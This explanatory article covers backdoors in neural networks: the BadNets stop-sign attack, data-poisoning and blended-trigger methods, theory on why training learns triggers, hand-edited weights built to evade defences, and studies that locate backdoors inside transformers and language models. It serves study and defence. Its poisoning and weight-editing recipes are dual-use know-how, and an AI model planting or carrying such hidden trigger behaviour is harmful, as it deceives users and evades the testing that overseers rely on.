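# BadNets backdoors: hidden behaviour in neural network weights and why it survives file conversion

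## What is a backdoor in a neural network?

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a neural network that recognises US traffic signs. It classifies most stop signs correctly, but the researchers trained it to label a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. When they stuck a note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

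A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern or condition, in this case the yellow note. An input with the trigger is called a triggered input, and one without it is a clean input. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means a covert way past a login. In a neural network, the hidden behaviour is stored in the numbers that the network learned, usually with no extra program code, so copying those numbers into another file format will usually preserve the behaviour.

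NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* with the first attack of this kind and notes that Chen and colleagues published a similar one at about the same time. Researchers have since planted backdoors in models that process speech, text and suspected malware. Attacks on face recognition have used ordinary sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function, f(x; w). The input x might be an image, written as a long list of pixel brightnesses. The weights w are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that the network learns in training. The architecture is the fixed sequence of operations, and the weights determine what those operations compute.

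The operations come in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function:

a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the output of the previous layer (for the first layer, the image itself), W_i is a table of weights, b_i is a list of constants called biases, which also count as weights, and φ is the non-linear function. Each number in a_i is the activation of one neuron. A common choice for φ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. ReLU also lets a neuron output zero for nearly every input and a positive number for a few.

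A neuron might have three inputs, the brightness of three pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, it outputs how much brighter the first pixel is than the second, acting as a crude edge detector. With weights (0, 0, 1) and bias −0.9, it outputs zero unless the third pixel is brighter than 0.9. The program is the same in both cases (three multiplications, a sum and a ReLU), so someone reading it can't tell which of the two jobs the neuron does.

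The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The 95% for the stop sign with the note on it is one of these numbers. It reflects how far the logit for "speed limit" was above the others, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

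Training is the search for good weights. It needs examples with known labels and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers lie from those labels. For classifiers the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. The training algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for

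w* = argmin over w of Σ_j loss(f(x_j; w), z_j)

where x_j is a training example and z_j its label. For a large network the search finds only an approximate solution. Nothing in the formula separates a sensible label from a malicious one. If some of the examples are stop signs with yellow notes and the label "speed limit", then weights that reproduce those labels have a lower loss than weights that do not.

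Developers then test the trained network on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. A network with a backdoor can do well on this set, unlike one that has merely memorised its training examples.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Gu and colleagues define the attacker's aim as two conditions on the weights. Accuracy on the user's validation set must meet the user's target, or the user will reject the model. On every input that contains the trigger, the answer must also differ from the one an honestly trained network would give. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer, as with the stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

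Two measurements correspond to these conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Knowing one gives little information about the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user has 10,000 clean validation images, and somebody who knows the trigger has 1,000 images of stop signs with the note attached.

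| | Honestly trained network | Network with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly, of 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,694 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.00% | 96.94% |
| Triggered stop signs classified as "speed limit", of 1,000 | 10 | 960 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 96% |

The user sees only the 96.94% score and normally has no honestly trained network to compare it with. Even with one, a difference of six images in 10,000 would not be suspicious, because chance in the choice of test images alone moves a score near 97% by about 0.17 percentage points in either direction. A test on a million clean images would measure clean accuracy more precisely but would still include no triggered input, so the result would be the same whether the attack success rate was 0% or 100%. If one stop sign in the original 10,000 happened to carry a yellow note and triggered the backdoor, the score would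 drop by only 0.01 percentage points. Gu and colleagues also concluded that clean test images do not reveal a backdoor, since their backdoored networks made about as few errors on them as honestly trained ones did. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) likewise describe backdoors as dormant in normal testing in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

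A user could look for a backdoor by trying every possible trigger, but the number of possibilities grows quickly with the size of the patch. Black-and-white patches of three by three pixels come in 512 patterns, and each fits in 676 places on an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes about 346,000 combinations, few enough to test. Patches of five by five pixels give more than 19 billion, and colour, larger images and triggers that are not patches add even more. Without some clue from the model itself, a search that had to find the exact pattern would be hopeless.

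Attack success rates also need a baseline, because a network without a backdoor will sometimes mistake a triggered image for the attacker's target class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this baseline by training on entirely clean labels and then applying the trigger to 1,000 test images of one class. Only 0.1% of triggered trucks were classified as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs were classified as cats, since networks confuse dogs with cats anyway. A reported success rate of 6% would therefore be strong evidence of a truck-to-deer backdoor but no evidence of a dog-to-cat one.

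The trigger can also lower accuracy in a network that has no backdoor. In the *BadNets* experiments, such a network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried a yellow square. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deals with both problems by running the same triggered images through a backdoored model and a corresponding clean one, and attributing only the difference to the backdoor. This comparison is hardly necessary for a success rate of 96%, but it is necessary for the lower rates that remain after somebody has tried to remove a backdoor.

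### What a backdoor is not

Like a backdoor, an adversarial example makes a network give a wrong answer to an altered input, and the two attacks can look the same. NIST cites work in which black and white stickers on road signs fooled a sign classifier that nobody had tampered with. In that kind of attack, the attacker computes an input that exploits weak points in the existing weights. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first, and training then fits the weights to it. The attacker can therefore pick something inconspicuous, as Gu and colleagues point out, whereas the computation determines the pattern on an adversarial sticker. It also means that the attacker must act twice, during training and again when the model is in use.

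A rough way to tell a backdoor trigger from an adversarial example is to try the same sticker on another model. A yellow note that triggers a backdoor in one sign classifier should do little to an unrelated classifier from an honest source. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is not sharp. Some adversarial patterns are universal, meaning that a single pattern fools a network on most images, as a trigger does. Reese and colleagues also found models with trigger-like weaknesses that no one had planted. Such a model had learned a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a trigger. NIST reports a theoretical result that, without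 further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A model's behaviour may therefore show that it has an exploitable weakness without showing whether someone planted it, which depends on the model's history.

Gu and colleagues expected that eliminating adversarial examples would not also eliminate backdoors. A neural network is meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially, and a backdoor is an instance of this.

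The term "poisoning" also causes confusion. Poisoning a model means interfering with its training, for example by slipping bad examples into the data, and it can create a backdoor. But much poisoning aims only to make the model useless. In an early attack on spam filters, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. NIST notes that this kind of damage shows up in standard performance figures. Gu and colleagues discuss an intermediate case, an attack by Shen and colleagues on a model that many users train together. By poisoning 10% of the data, the attacker could get one class misclassified 99% of the time. A validation set would expose this attack because it needs no trigger, so the class fails on clean inputs. An attacker who has the model's weights can also create a backdoor without poisoning, by editing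 the weights directly.

Malware in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. A language model consists of weights and code that uses them, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, and an attacker can tamper with either. Some attackers hide a malicious program in the model file or its metadata, so that loading the file runs the program on the user's computer. The program can then do anything other malware can, such as steal data, whatever input the model later receives. A backdoor in the weights runs no foreign program. The computer performs its usual multiplications and additions, and the harm comes from the model's output. Such a file contains no malware, so a malware scanner that passes it is working correctly.

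### How an attacker gets in

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists three ways to insert a backdoor: poisoning the data, adding malicious code to the training process, and changing the weights directly. In practice, users are exposed to these attacks when they rely on strangers for data, training code or weights.

An attacker who only contributes examples to the training data has the least control, because they cannot choose the architecture, the training algorithm or the rest of the data. But access can be easy. Developers of large models collect text and images from across the web, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. Even so, NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world. Its documented cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted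 within a day in 2016, mass mailings against Gmail's spam filter, and doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new data after their release. NIST mentions no trigger in any of them, so they are evidence that outsiders tamper with training data, but little evidence of how common planted backdoors are.

A training service has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues examine a case where a user without enough computing power sends a training set and a description of the architecture to a provider, which sends back trained weights. The provider can add or relabel examples, change the settings of the training algorithm, or set weights by hand. The weights only have to fit the architecture the user specified and reach the accuracy the user expects.

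The last way to introduce a backdoor is through a published checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that anyone can download. The publisher may have trained the model from scratch, or may have altered a good model and uploaded it again. Users commonly train a checkpoint further to adapt it to their own task. It often comes with a public validation set, but this does not help against a backdoor, for the reasons above. The IARPA programme concentrated on models whose training had already finished because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organisations often take models from vendors or open repositories with little or no view of the training data. These organisations therefore have to examine the model itself.

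## How does the BadNets attack put a backdoor into a network?

In the 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues, the user fixes the architecture and an outside trainer returns only the weights. The user measures the network's accuracy on a validation set the trainer has never seen, and accepts the weights if accuracy reaches a target a\*. The target might come from a service contract, from what the user knows about the task, or from a simpler model the user trained in-house.

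Write w\* for the weights that honest training would have produced and w_adv for the ones that a dishonest trainer returns. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. In symbols, the attacker's two conditions are

accuracy of f(·; w_adv) on the validation set ≥ a\*

and, for every x with P(x) = 1,

class of f(x; w_adv) = l(x) ≠ class of f(x; w\*)

where l(x) is the attacker's answer for that input. In a targeted attack l may be a constant, such as "speed limit" for every triggered sign, or it may depend on the input, for instance by swapping two labels. The second condition is an ideal. In practice an attacker settles for a high attack success rate.

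The user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker cannot add layers to the network. Without that limit, the obvious way to meet both conditions would be to add a second network that detects the trigger and a switch that replaces the first network's answer when the trigger is found. Gu and colleagues asked whether one ordinary network could imitate this larger system with the right weights alone.

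### Poisoning the digits

The attack was first tested on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small tables of weights called filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, which combine the results. It had about 281,000 weights in all. When trained without the backdoor, it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly.

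One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean digit image, so none of them could set off the backdoor by accident.

The attacker picks a fraction p of the training images at random, copies them, adds the trigger to the copies and changes the copies' labels. The attacker then retrains the network on the originals and the copies together. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so p = 0.1 would mean 6,000 copies. Suppose the trigger is a bright pixel in the corner, and the attacker wants the network to read any digit with that pixel as the next digit up. An image of a 7 stays in the training set with the label 7, and its copy with the bright pixel gets the label 8. The two images differ only in that pixel, so only the pixel can account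 for the different labels.

The network now minimises a loss with two parts:

L(w) = Σ over D of loss(f(x_j; w), z_j) + Σ over C of loss(f(T(x_j); w), t(z_j))

D is the original training set, and C is the set of images that the attacker copied from it. T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and t(z) is the label that replaces z. The first sum is the loss that honest training minimizes, and the second is low only if the network gives images with the trigger the attacker's labels. Since C has p times as many images as D, p controls how much the second sum counts. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the number of images per step before the loss would settle. Whoever trains the network is free to make such changes.

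BadNets tested the single-target attack on 90 networks, one for each way of mislabelling one digit as another. Compared with a network trained without the backdoor, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell by 0.05 points. On triggered images, an error means that the network did not give the attacker's label. The highest such error rate was 0.09%, in the network trained to label a 1 as a 5.

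The all-to-all attack, which changes each digit's label to the next one up, is harder because the network has to detect the trigger pixel and still recognize the digit. The BadNet's error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network on clean images. These similar rates would be expected if most of the errors on triggered images came from digits that are hard to read anyway. The digit 9 had the highest error both for the honestly trained network on clean images and for the BadNet on triggered images.

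As the share of triggered images in the training set grew, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean ones rose. The attack still worked when the share was 10%. Gu and colleagues did not look for the smallest share that would work, since their attacker runs the whole training process and has little reason to keep it low.

### Traffic signs

MNIST is an easy case, with tidy digits and a trigger that never moves. Road signs appear at many sizes and angles, and the network must find a sign in the picture before classifying it. For this task, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, and a US dataset of 8,612 images with a box marking each sign's position. They sorted the signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

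The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign. The researchers pasted them digitally onto the bottom of the sign and used the box to scale them. They could not tilt the sticker to match the sign, because the dataset does not record the angle. For each trigger they trained one network to classify triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, with these results:

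| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs classified as "speed limit" | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered stop signs, and a user who required 87% average accuracy would have accepted all three networks. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (middle row) fell in every BadNet, by 12 points in the one with the bomb trigger. A user who set a separate target for each class might well have rejected that network. Gu and colleagues compare average accuracies, which hide this drop.

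The researchers also trained three networks to give a randomly chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger was present. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the honestly trained network. Random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the network must still recognise the sign and then choose a different class. This BadNet's average accuracy on clean signs fell to 86.4%, a larger drop than in any of the targeted attacks.

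Although the network had learned the backdoor from digital stickers, a real Post-it note on a stop sign outdoors also triggered it. This result comes from a single photograph, so it doesn't show how reliably the backdoor works in other light or from other angles.

### Smaller and less visible poison

Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less power. Theirs knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip a few images into the training set of a face recognition system. To hide the trigger from anyone who looks through the data, they blended it into the picture:

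poisoned image = α · trigger + (1 − α) · original image

A pair of purple sunglasses blended into a photo of a face at α = 0.2 is hard to make out. To use the backdoor, the attacker can wear real sunglasses, which corresponds to α = 1. In tests, adding 57 of these blended images to some 600,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate above 90%. That is about one image in 10,000, but this ratio somewhat overstates how little poison the attack needs. The dataset covers 1,283 people, so the impersonated person would have had fewer than 500 clean images on average, and the poisoned images would have made up roughly a tenth of those with that person's label.

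Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the original BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and needed only about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, or 0.15%. They also showed that a weakness of the method is that the poisoned images have plainly wrong labels, which makes them easier to detect. A classifier trained on just 1,024 trusted images gave many of the poisoned images a high loss. When the researchers looked through the 300 most suspicious images, they found about 20 of the 100 they had planted.

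Turner and colleagues therefore looked for an attack that uses only correctly labelled images. Adding the trigger to some pictures of birds labelled "bird" did not work. Even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird by its appearance, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. The researchers then distorted the pictures before adding the trigger, making them hard for a network to classify but changing them so slightly that a person would still accept the label. With 75 of these pictures, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Throughout training, the loss on the distorted pictures stayed high if the researchers removed the trigger, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

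### Why training learns the trigger

The failed attempt with undistorted birds suggests that a network learns a trigger when the trigger predicts something that the rest of the image does not. The original BadNets attack is an extreme case. In its training data, a stop sign with the sticker is always labelled "speed limit", although everything else in the image predicts "stop".

The triggered examples also reinforce one another. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, points out that in an attack with one target class they all train the network towards the same answer, whereas clean examples train it towards many. This may explain why networks often learn the backdoor first. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks, including BadNets, and in all of them the loss fell much faster on triggered examples than on clean ones. *BackdoorBench* found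 the same in most cases, but in some BadNets attacks the network learned the triggered examples more slowly than the clean ones and the attack success rate was still high. A defender who looks for examples that the network learns unusually quickly could miss such a backdoor.

A consistent predictor is no use to a network that has no room for it. A simplified classifier shows what "room" means. Suppose it has to tell 7s from 8s with a single score, where a negative score means 7 and a positive one means 8:

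score = (weighted sum of the other pixels) + v · x_c

Here x_c is the brightness of the corner pixel and v is its weight. Because x_c is zero in every clean image, v can take any value without changing the answer for any of them. If a typical 7 scores −5, then setting v = 10 leaves the score at −5 when the corner is dark and raises it to +5 when the corner is bright. In the two-part loss above, v affects only the second sum, so the clean examples don't constrain it, and training on every triggered 7 labelled 8 increases it.

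Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this idea into a general theory. They consider a family of classifiers, one of which gives the correct answer on all real data. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from real data, that it can label in every combination while still giving the correct answers on real data. In the example, the 7s with a bright corner form one such set. For linear classifiers with d inputs whose data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, and any change to the input at right angles to those s dimensions can serve as a trigger. If d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction usually works, so the attacker need not have seen the data.

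Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that a permitted trigger can produce, and cannot if it is zero. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of poisoned examples that is enough is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether. The number of clean examples does not appear in this expression. As the clean dataset grows, the poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero, which fits the small numbers that Chen and colleagues and Turner and colleagues needed.

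The theory also describes tasks that are safe from backdoors. If the real data fill the whole space of possible inputs, some linear classifiers have a capacity of zero, because any change that relabels the triggered inputs also relabels some real ones. Photographs, by contrast, make up only a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

These theorems do not strictly cover the MNIST network. They assume two classes, a learner that fits its training data perfectly, and a backdoor that does not reduce clean accuracy, and the worked examples are much simpler than neural networks. Still, a network with 281,000 weights and 60,000 training images very probably has the capacity to learn one more rule about one pixel. Real attackers also have more freedom than the theorems assume, since they can accept a small loss of clean accuracy, as the road-sign results show.

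Some triggers are easier to learn than others. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, for a class of linear models, a trigger works best along a direction in which clean data vary least. The dark corner of an MNIST image is the limiting case because it does not vary at all across clean images.

They also found that the trigger in the training data can be too strong. In the example above, suppose the attacker can show the finished classifier only a trigger of strength 0.8. If the training trigger had strength 1, then v = 10 fits the training images, and the 0.8 trigger moves a 7 from −5 to +3. If the training trigger had strength 4, then v = 2.5 already fits the training images, and the 0.8 trigger moves a 7 only to −3, so the backdoor fails. A very faint training trigger also fails, because it would need a very large v, which training usually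 discourages. Flynn and colleagues saw the attack success rate rise and then fall as the training trigger got stronger in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10.

A neural network can do more than put a weight on a pixel, because it can also form new features during training. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study what this adds with a model small enough to solve exactly:

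f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The term w · x is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to the direction u, and β is its weight. With clean data, training leaves β at zero. If a fraction π of one class carries a trigger of strength α, and u points along the trigger, then β becomes negative, with a magnitude proportional to πα². The squared term then detects the trigger and shifts a triggered input's score towards the attacker's class by an amount proportional to πα⁴, compared with πα² for the linear term alone. Clean accuracy changes by an amount of order π², which is negligible when π is small.

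The trigger strength needed for a fixed attack success rate is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2) without the detector and to π^(−1/4) with it. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong without the detector, but only about three times as strong with it. In a simulation based on the statistics of MNIST 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack success rate was 15% without the detector and 97% with it. The formulas also imply that the attacker needs the weakest trigger where the data vary least, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues, although the paper's commentary states the opposite.

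Seddik and Seddik's main idealisation is to point the feature at the trigger by hand. When they let training choose the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also trained a full network with its features frozen and again with them free to adapt. The network with adaptable features needed a weaker trigger at every level of poisoning. Gu and colleagues found such detectors in real BadNets, where some filters in their digit networks and neurons in their road-sign networks respond specifically to the trigger.

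## Where in the weights is the backdoor?

In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the network's ordinary weights have to both classify the image and detect the trigger. If a separate detector and switch handled the trigger, the backdoor would be in one place, and an inspector could find the extra parts and delete them. A network with only three input pixels is enough to show how the same weights can do both jobs.

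### A network with three pixels

The network receives three brightnesses between 0 and 1, called p1, p2 and p3. Its task is to answer A if the first pixel is brighter than the second, and B if the second is brighter than the first. The third pixel is dark in every clean image, like the corner of an MNIST digit. The network has three hidden neurons and two logits:

h1 = ReLU(p1 − p2)

h2 = ReLU(p2 − p1)

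h3 = ReLU(1.3 p3 − 0.3)

A = 2 h1

B = 2 h2 + 6 h3

For the clean input (0.9, 0.2, 0), h1 is 0.7 and the other two neurons output zero. The logits are A = 1.4 and B = 0, so the network correctly answers A. Setting the third pixel to 1 leaves h1 and h2 unchanged but raises h3 from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 6, so the network now answers B. A never exceeds 2, so every other triggered input also gets the answer B, and the attack success rate is 100%.

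An honest network of the same shape has zeros in place of 1.3, −0.3 and 6. With all the zeros written out, each network has 20 weights, and 17 of them agree:

| Weights into | Inputs, in order | Honest network | Network with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | p1, p2, p3, bias | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| h2 | p1, p2, p3, bias | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| h3 | p1, p2, p3, bias | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.3, −0.3 |
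| A | h1, h2, h3, bias | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | h1, h2, h3, bias | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 6, 0 |

On clean inputs h3 is zero, so the two networks produce exactly the same logits. They also run the same program, with the same multiplications, sums and ReLUs in the same order, so an inspector would find no extra line of code or operation. A programmer would write the backdoor as a condition, "if the third pixel is bright, answer B", but here the arithmetic produces that behaviour. The bias of −0.3 keeps h3 at zero until p3 exceeds 0.23, so a faint smudge has no effect. Once p3 exceeds 0.49, the weight of 6 makes B larger than A whatever the first two pixels are.

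Even in this network, it isn't obvious which numbers "are" the backdoor. Setting either 1.3 or 6 to zero disables it, but it still works with the bias set to zero, because h3 is then 1.3 for a triggered input and B rises to 7.8. Modest rounding would also leave the backdoor working, because it depends little on the exact values.

The backdoor also fits into a network with no neuron to spare. Take the honest network and change a single weight, so that the second neuron becomes

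h2 = ReLU(p2 − p1 + 4 p3)

Clean inputs again produce the same logits as they would without the backdoor. For the triggered input (0.9, 0.2, 1), h2 is 3.3, which gives B = 6.6 against A = 1.4. In the earlier version, deleting h3 removes the backdoor without affecting how the network classifies clean inputs. In this version, deleting h2 also removes the backdoor, but B is then always zero, so the network can no longer recognise class B. Researchers have found evidence of both arrangements in real networks.

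### Inside the original BadNets

Gu and colleagues looked for a trigger detector in the digit networks they had trained for the all-to-all attack. Each network's first layer has 16 filters of five by five weights, which they plotted as pictures. In both the network with the single-pixel trigger and the one with the larger pattern, some filters appeared to detect only the trigger, much like h3.

The same kind of plot showed no such filters in the road-sign networks. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small filter would match them all. In image networks, early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The road-sign networks may build their sticker detectors in the same way.

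The detector was visible in the last convolutional layer. For a network that gives random wrong answers to triggered signs, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over clean images and over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the others did not respond to it. When the researchers later amplified these three groups and retrained the network, it made more errors on triggered signs, so the neurons help cause the wrong answers as well as detect the sticker. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, though more slowly, so the backdoor was not completely separate from the network's normal work.

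This comparison requires images that contain the trigger. With only clean images, a user would see some neurons that almost never activate, but networks without a backdoor have such neurons too.

### Setting the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. They directly changed some of the weights of trained networks and left the architecture alone. They tested four architectures on four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and faces. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every model, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3%. The attacker did not need the original training data, only a small number of similar images.

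The three-pixel network suggests why this is possible. A single neuron can test a simple condition, and Hong and colleagues built single neurons that act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". If a and b are each either 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. Combining these operations gives more complicated conditions, which a network can test if it has enough unused neurons. Trained networks seem to have plenty. Hong and colleagues found that about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network could each be altered alone with a loss of less than 5% of the network's accuracy. Manoj and Blum's theory requires this kind of spare capacity.

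The face recognition network barely reacted to patterns in the corner of a photograph, because the training photographs had no recognisable part of a face there, so the researchers used a watermark instead. The honest three-pixel network doesn't react to p3 at all, because its hidden neurons all multiply it by zero. The trigger therefore can't reach the output layer, and changing the output weights alone could not create the backdoor.

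Findings about where trained backdoors sit in the weights may not apply to backdoors set by hand. Training puts a backdoor wherever that lowers the loss most easily, and researchers may find regularities in its position, but an attacker who edits the weights directly can choose another position. Hong and colleagues used this freedom to evade many defences built on the assumption that backdoors come from poisoned training.

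### One place or many

Most recent work on where backdoors sit concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many newer image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP, which works on each position separately.

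In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a backdoor can be compact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, to refuse any request containing a certain nonsense phrase. They then gave each neuron an on/off switch and trained the switches on 100 examples to turn off as few neurons as possible while making the model treat triggered requests normally and leaving its other answers unchanged. Turning off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero on requests like those used to plant the backdoor, and to 0.4% on a different set. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

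Across three backdoors and two models, the share of neurons removed ranged from 0.08% to 0.42%. Removal worked least well on a backdoor that made Llama misclassify news articles written in a poetic style. On articles from a new source, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time after the removal. A style has no fixed wording, which may make the neurons that detect it harder to isolate.

These percentages measure how little someone has to remove to break the backdoor, which can be much less than the backdoor uses. Yu and colleagues also looked for a set of neurons that could reproduce the refusal backdoor on its own. They needed about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in the other model, Qwen3-8B, where removing 0.18% had been enough to break the backdoor. Similarly, zeroing one weight in the three-pixel network breaks a backdoor that uses three.

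A low attack success rate after a removal can also be misleading. When Yu and colleagues left out one of the method's training techniques and removed only 0.10% of the neurons, the attack success rate and the mathematics score both fell to zero because the model no longer worked at all. Researchers who claim to have located a backdoor therefore need to test the model's other abilities too.

Studies of attention heads also suggest that backdoors are somewhat concentrated. According to *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the selective attention of a single head in certain critical layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers make certain heads show unusually consistent attention patterns in several language models. This is weaker evidence,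 because a head can react to a trigger without causing the attacker's output.

In image classifiers, a backdoor can be compact without occupying particular neurons. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compared the activations that an image produces with and without the trigger. The average difference over many images gave them a direction r, a particular mixture of increases and decreases across many neurons. They then removed this direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

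W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r has length 1 and rᵀ is r written as a row. After this change, the network can no longer write anything along r. In 33 models whose backdoors had worked at least 90% of the time, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The single exception among the attacks was a pattern blended into the whole image, on a dataset of 100 classes. The backdoor therefore depends on one direction, but the edit that removes it touches weights in every layer.

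Karayalçin and colleagues also followed the trigger through the layers. In early layers, information about a fixed trigger was spread over the image patches that contained it. That information then moved, often within two or three layers, into a summary token that the network uses for its final answer. This fits the idea that the road-sign network builds its detector gradually.

In Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, a backdoor shares many of its components with normal behaviour. The developers planted this harmless backdoor during the models' original training. A certain three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue it in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary text in these languages.

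Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on two inputs, one with the real trigger and one with a fake, and copied the activations of a single component from one run into the other. The change in the output measures how much that component contributes. They ranked the attention heads this way for the trigger and again for ordinary changes of language. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same on both lists, depending on the model and the language. By chance there would be almost no overlap. Removing the shared heads damaged the models' German, as expected, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suspect that French is close to a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

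Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the version with eight billion weights. Early in the network, many attention heads combine the pieces of the phrase at the last position of the text. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together contribute 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where simple classifiers trained to recognise French in the activations still label them as English. The MLP in the last layer, which accounts for about 63% of the effect, turns the signal into high logits for French words.

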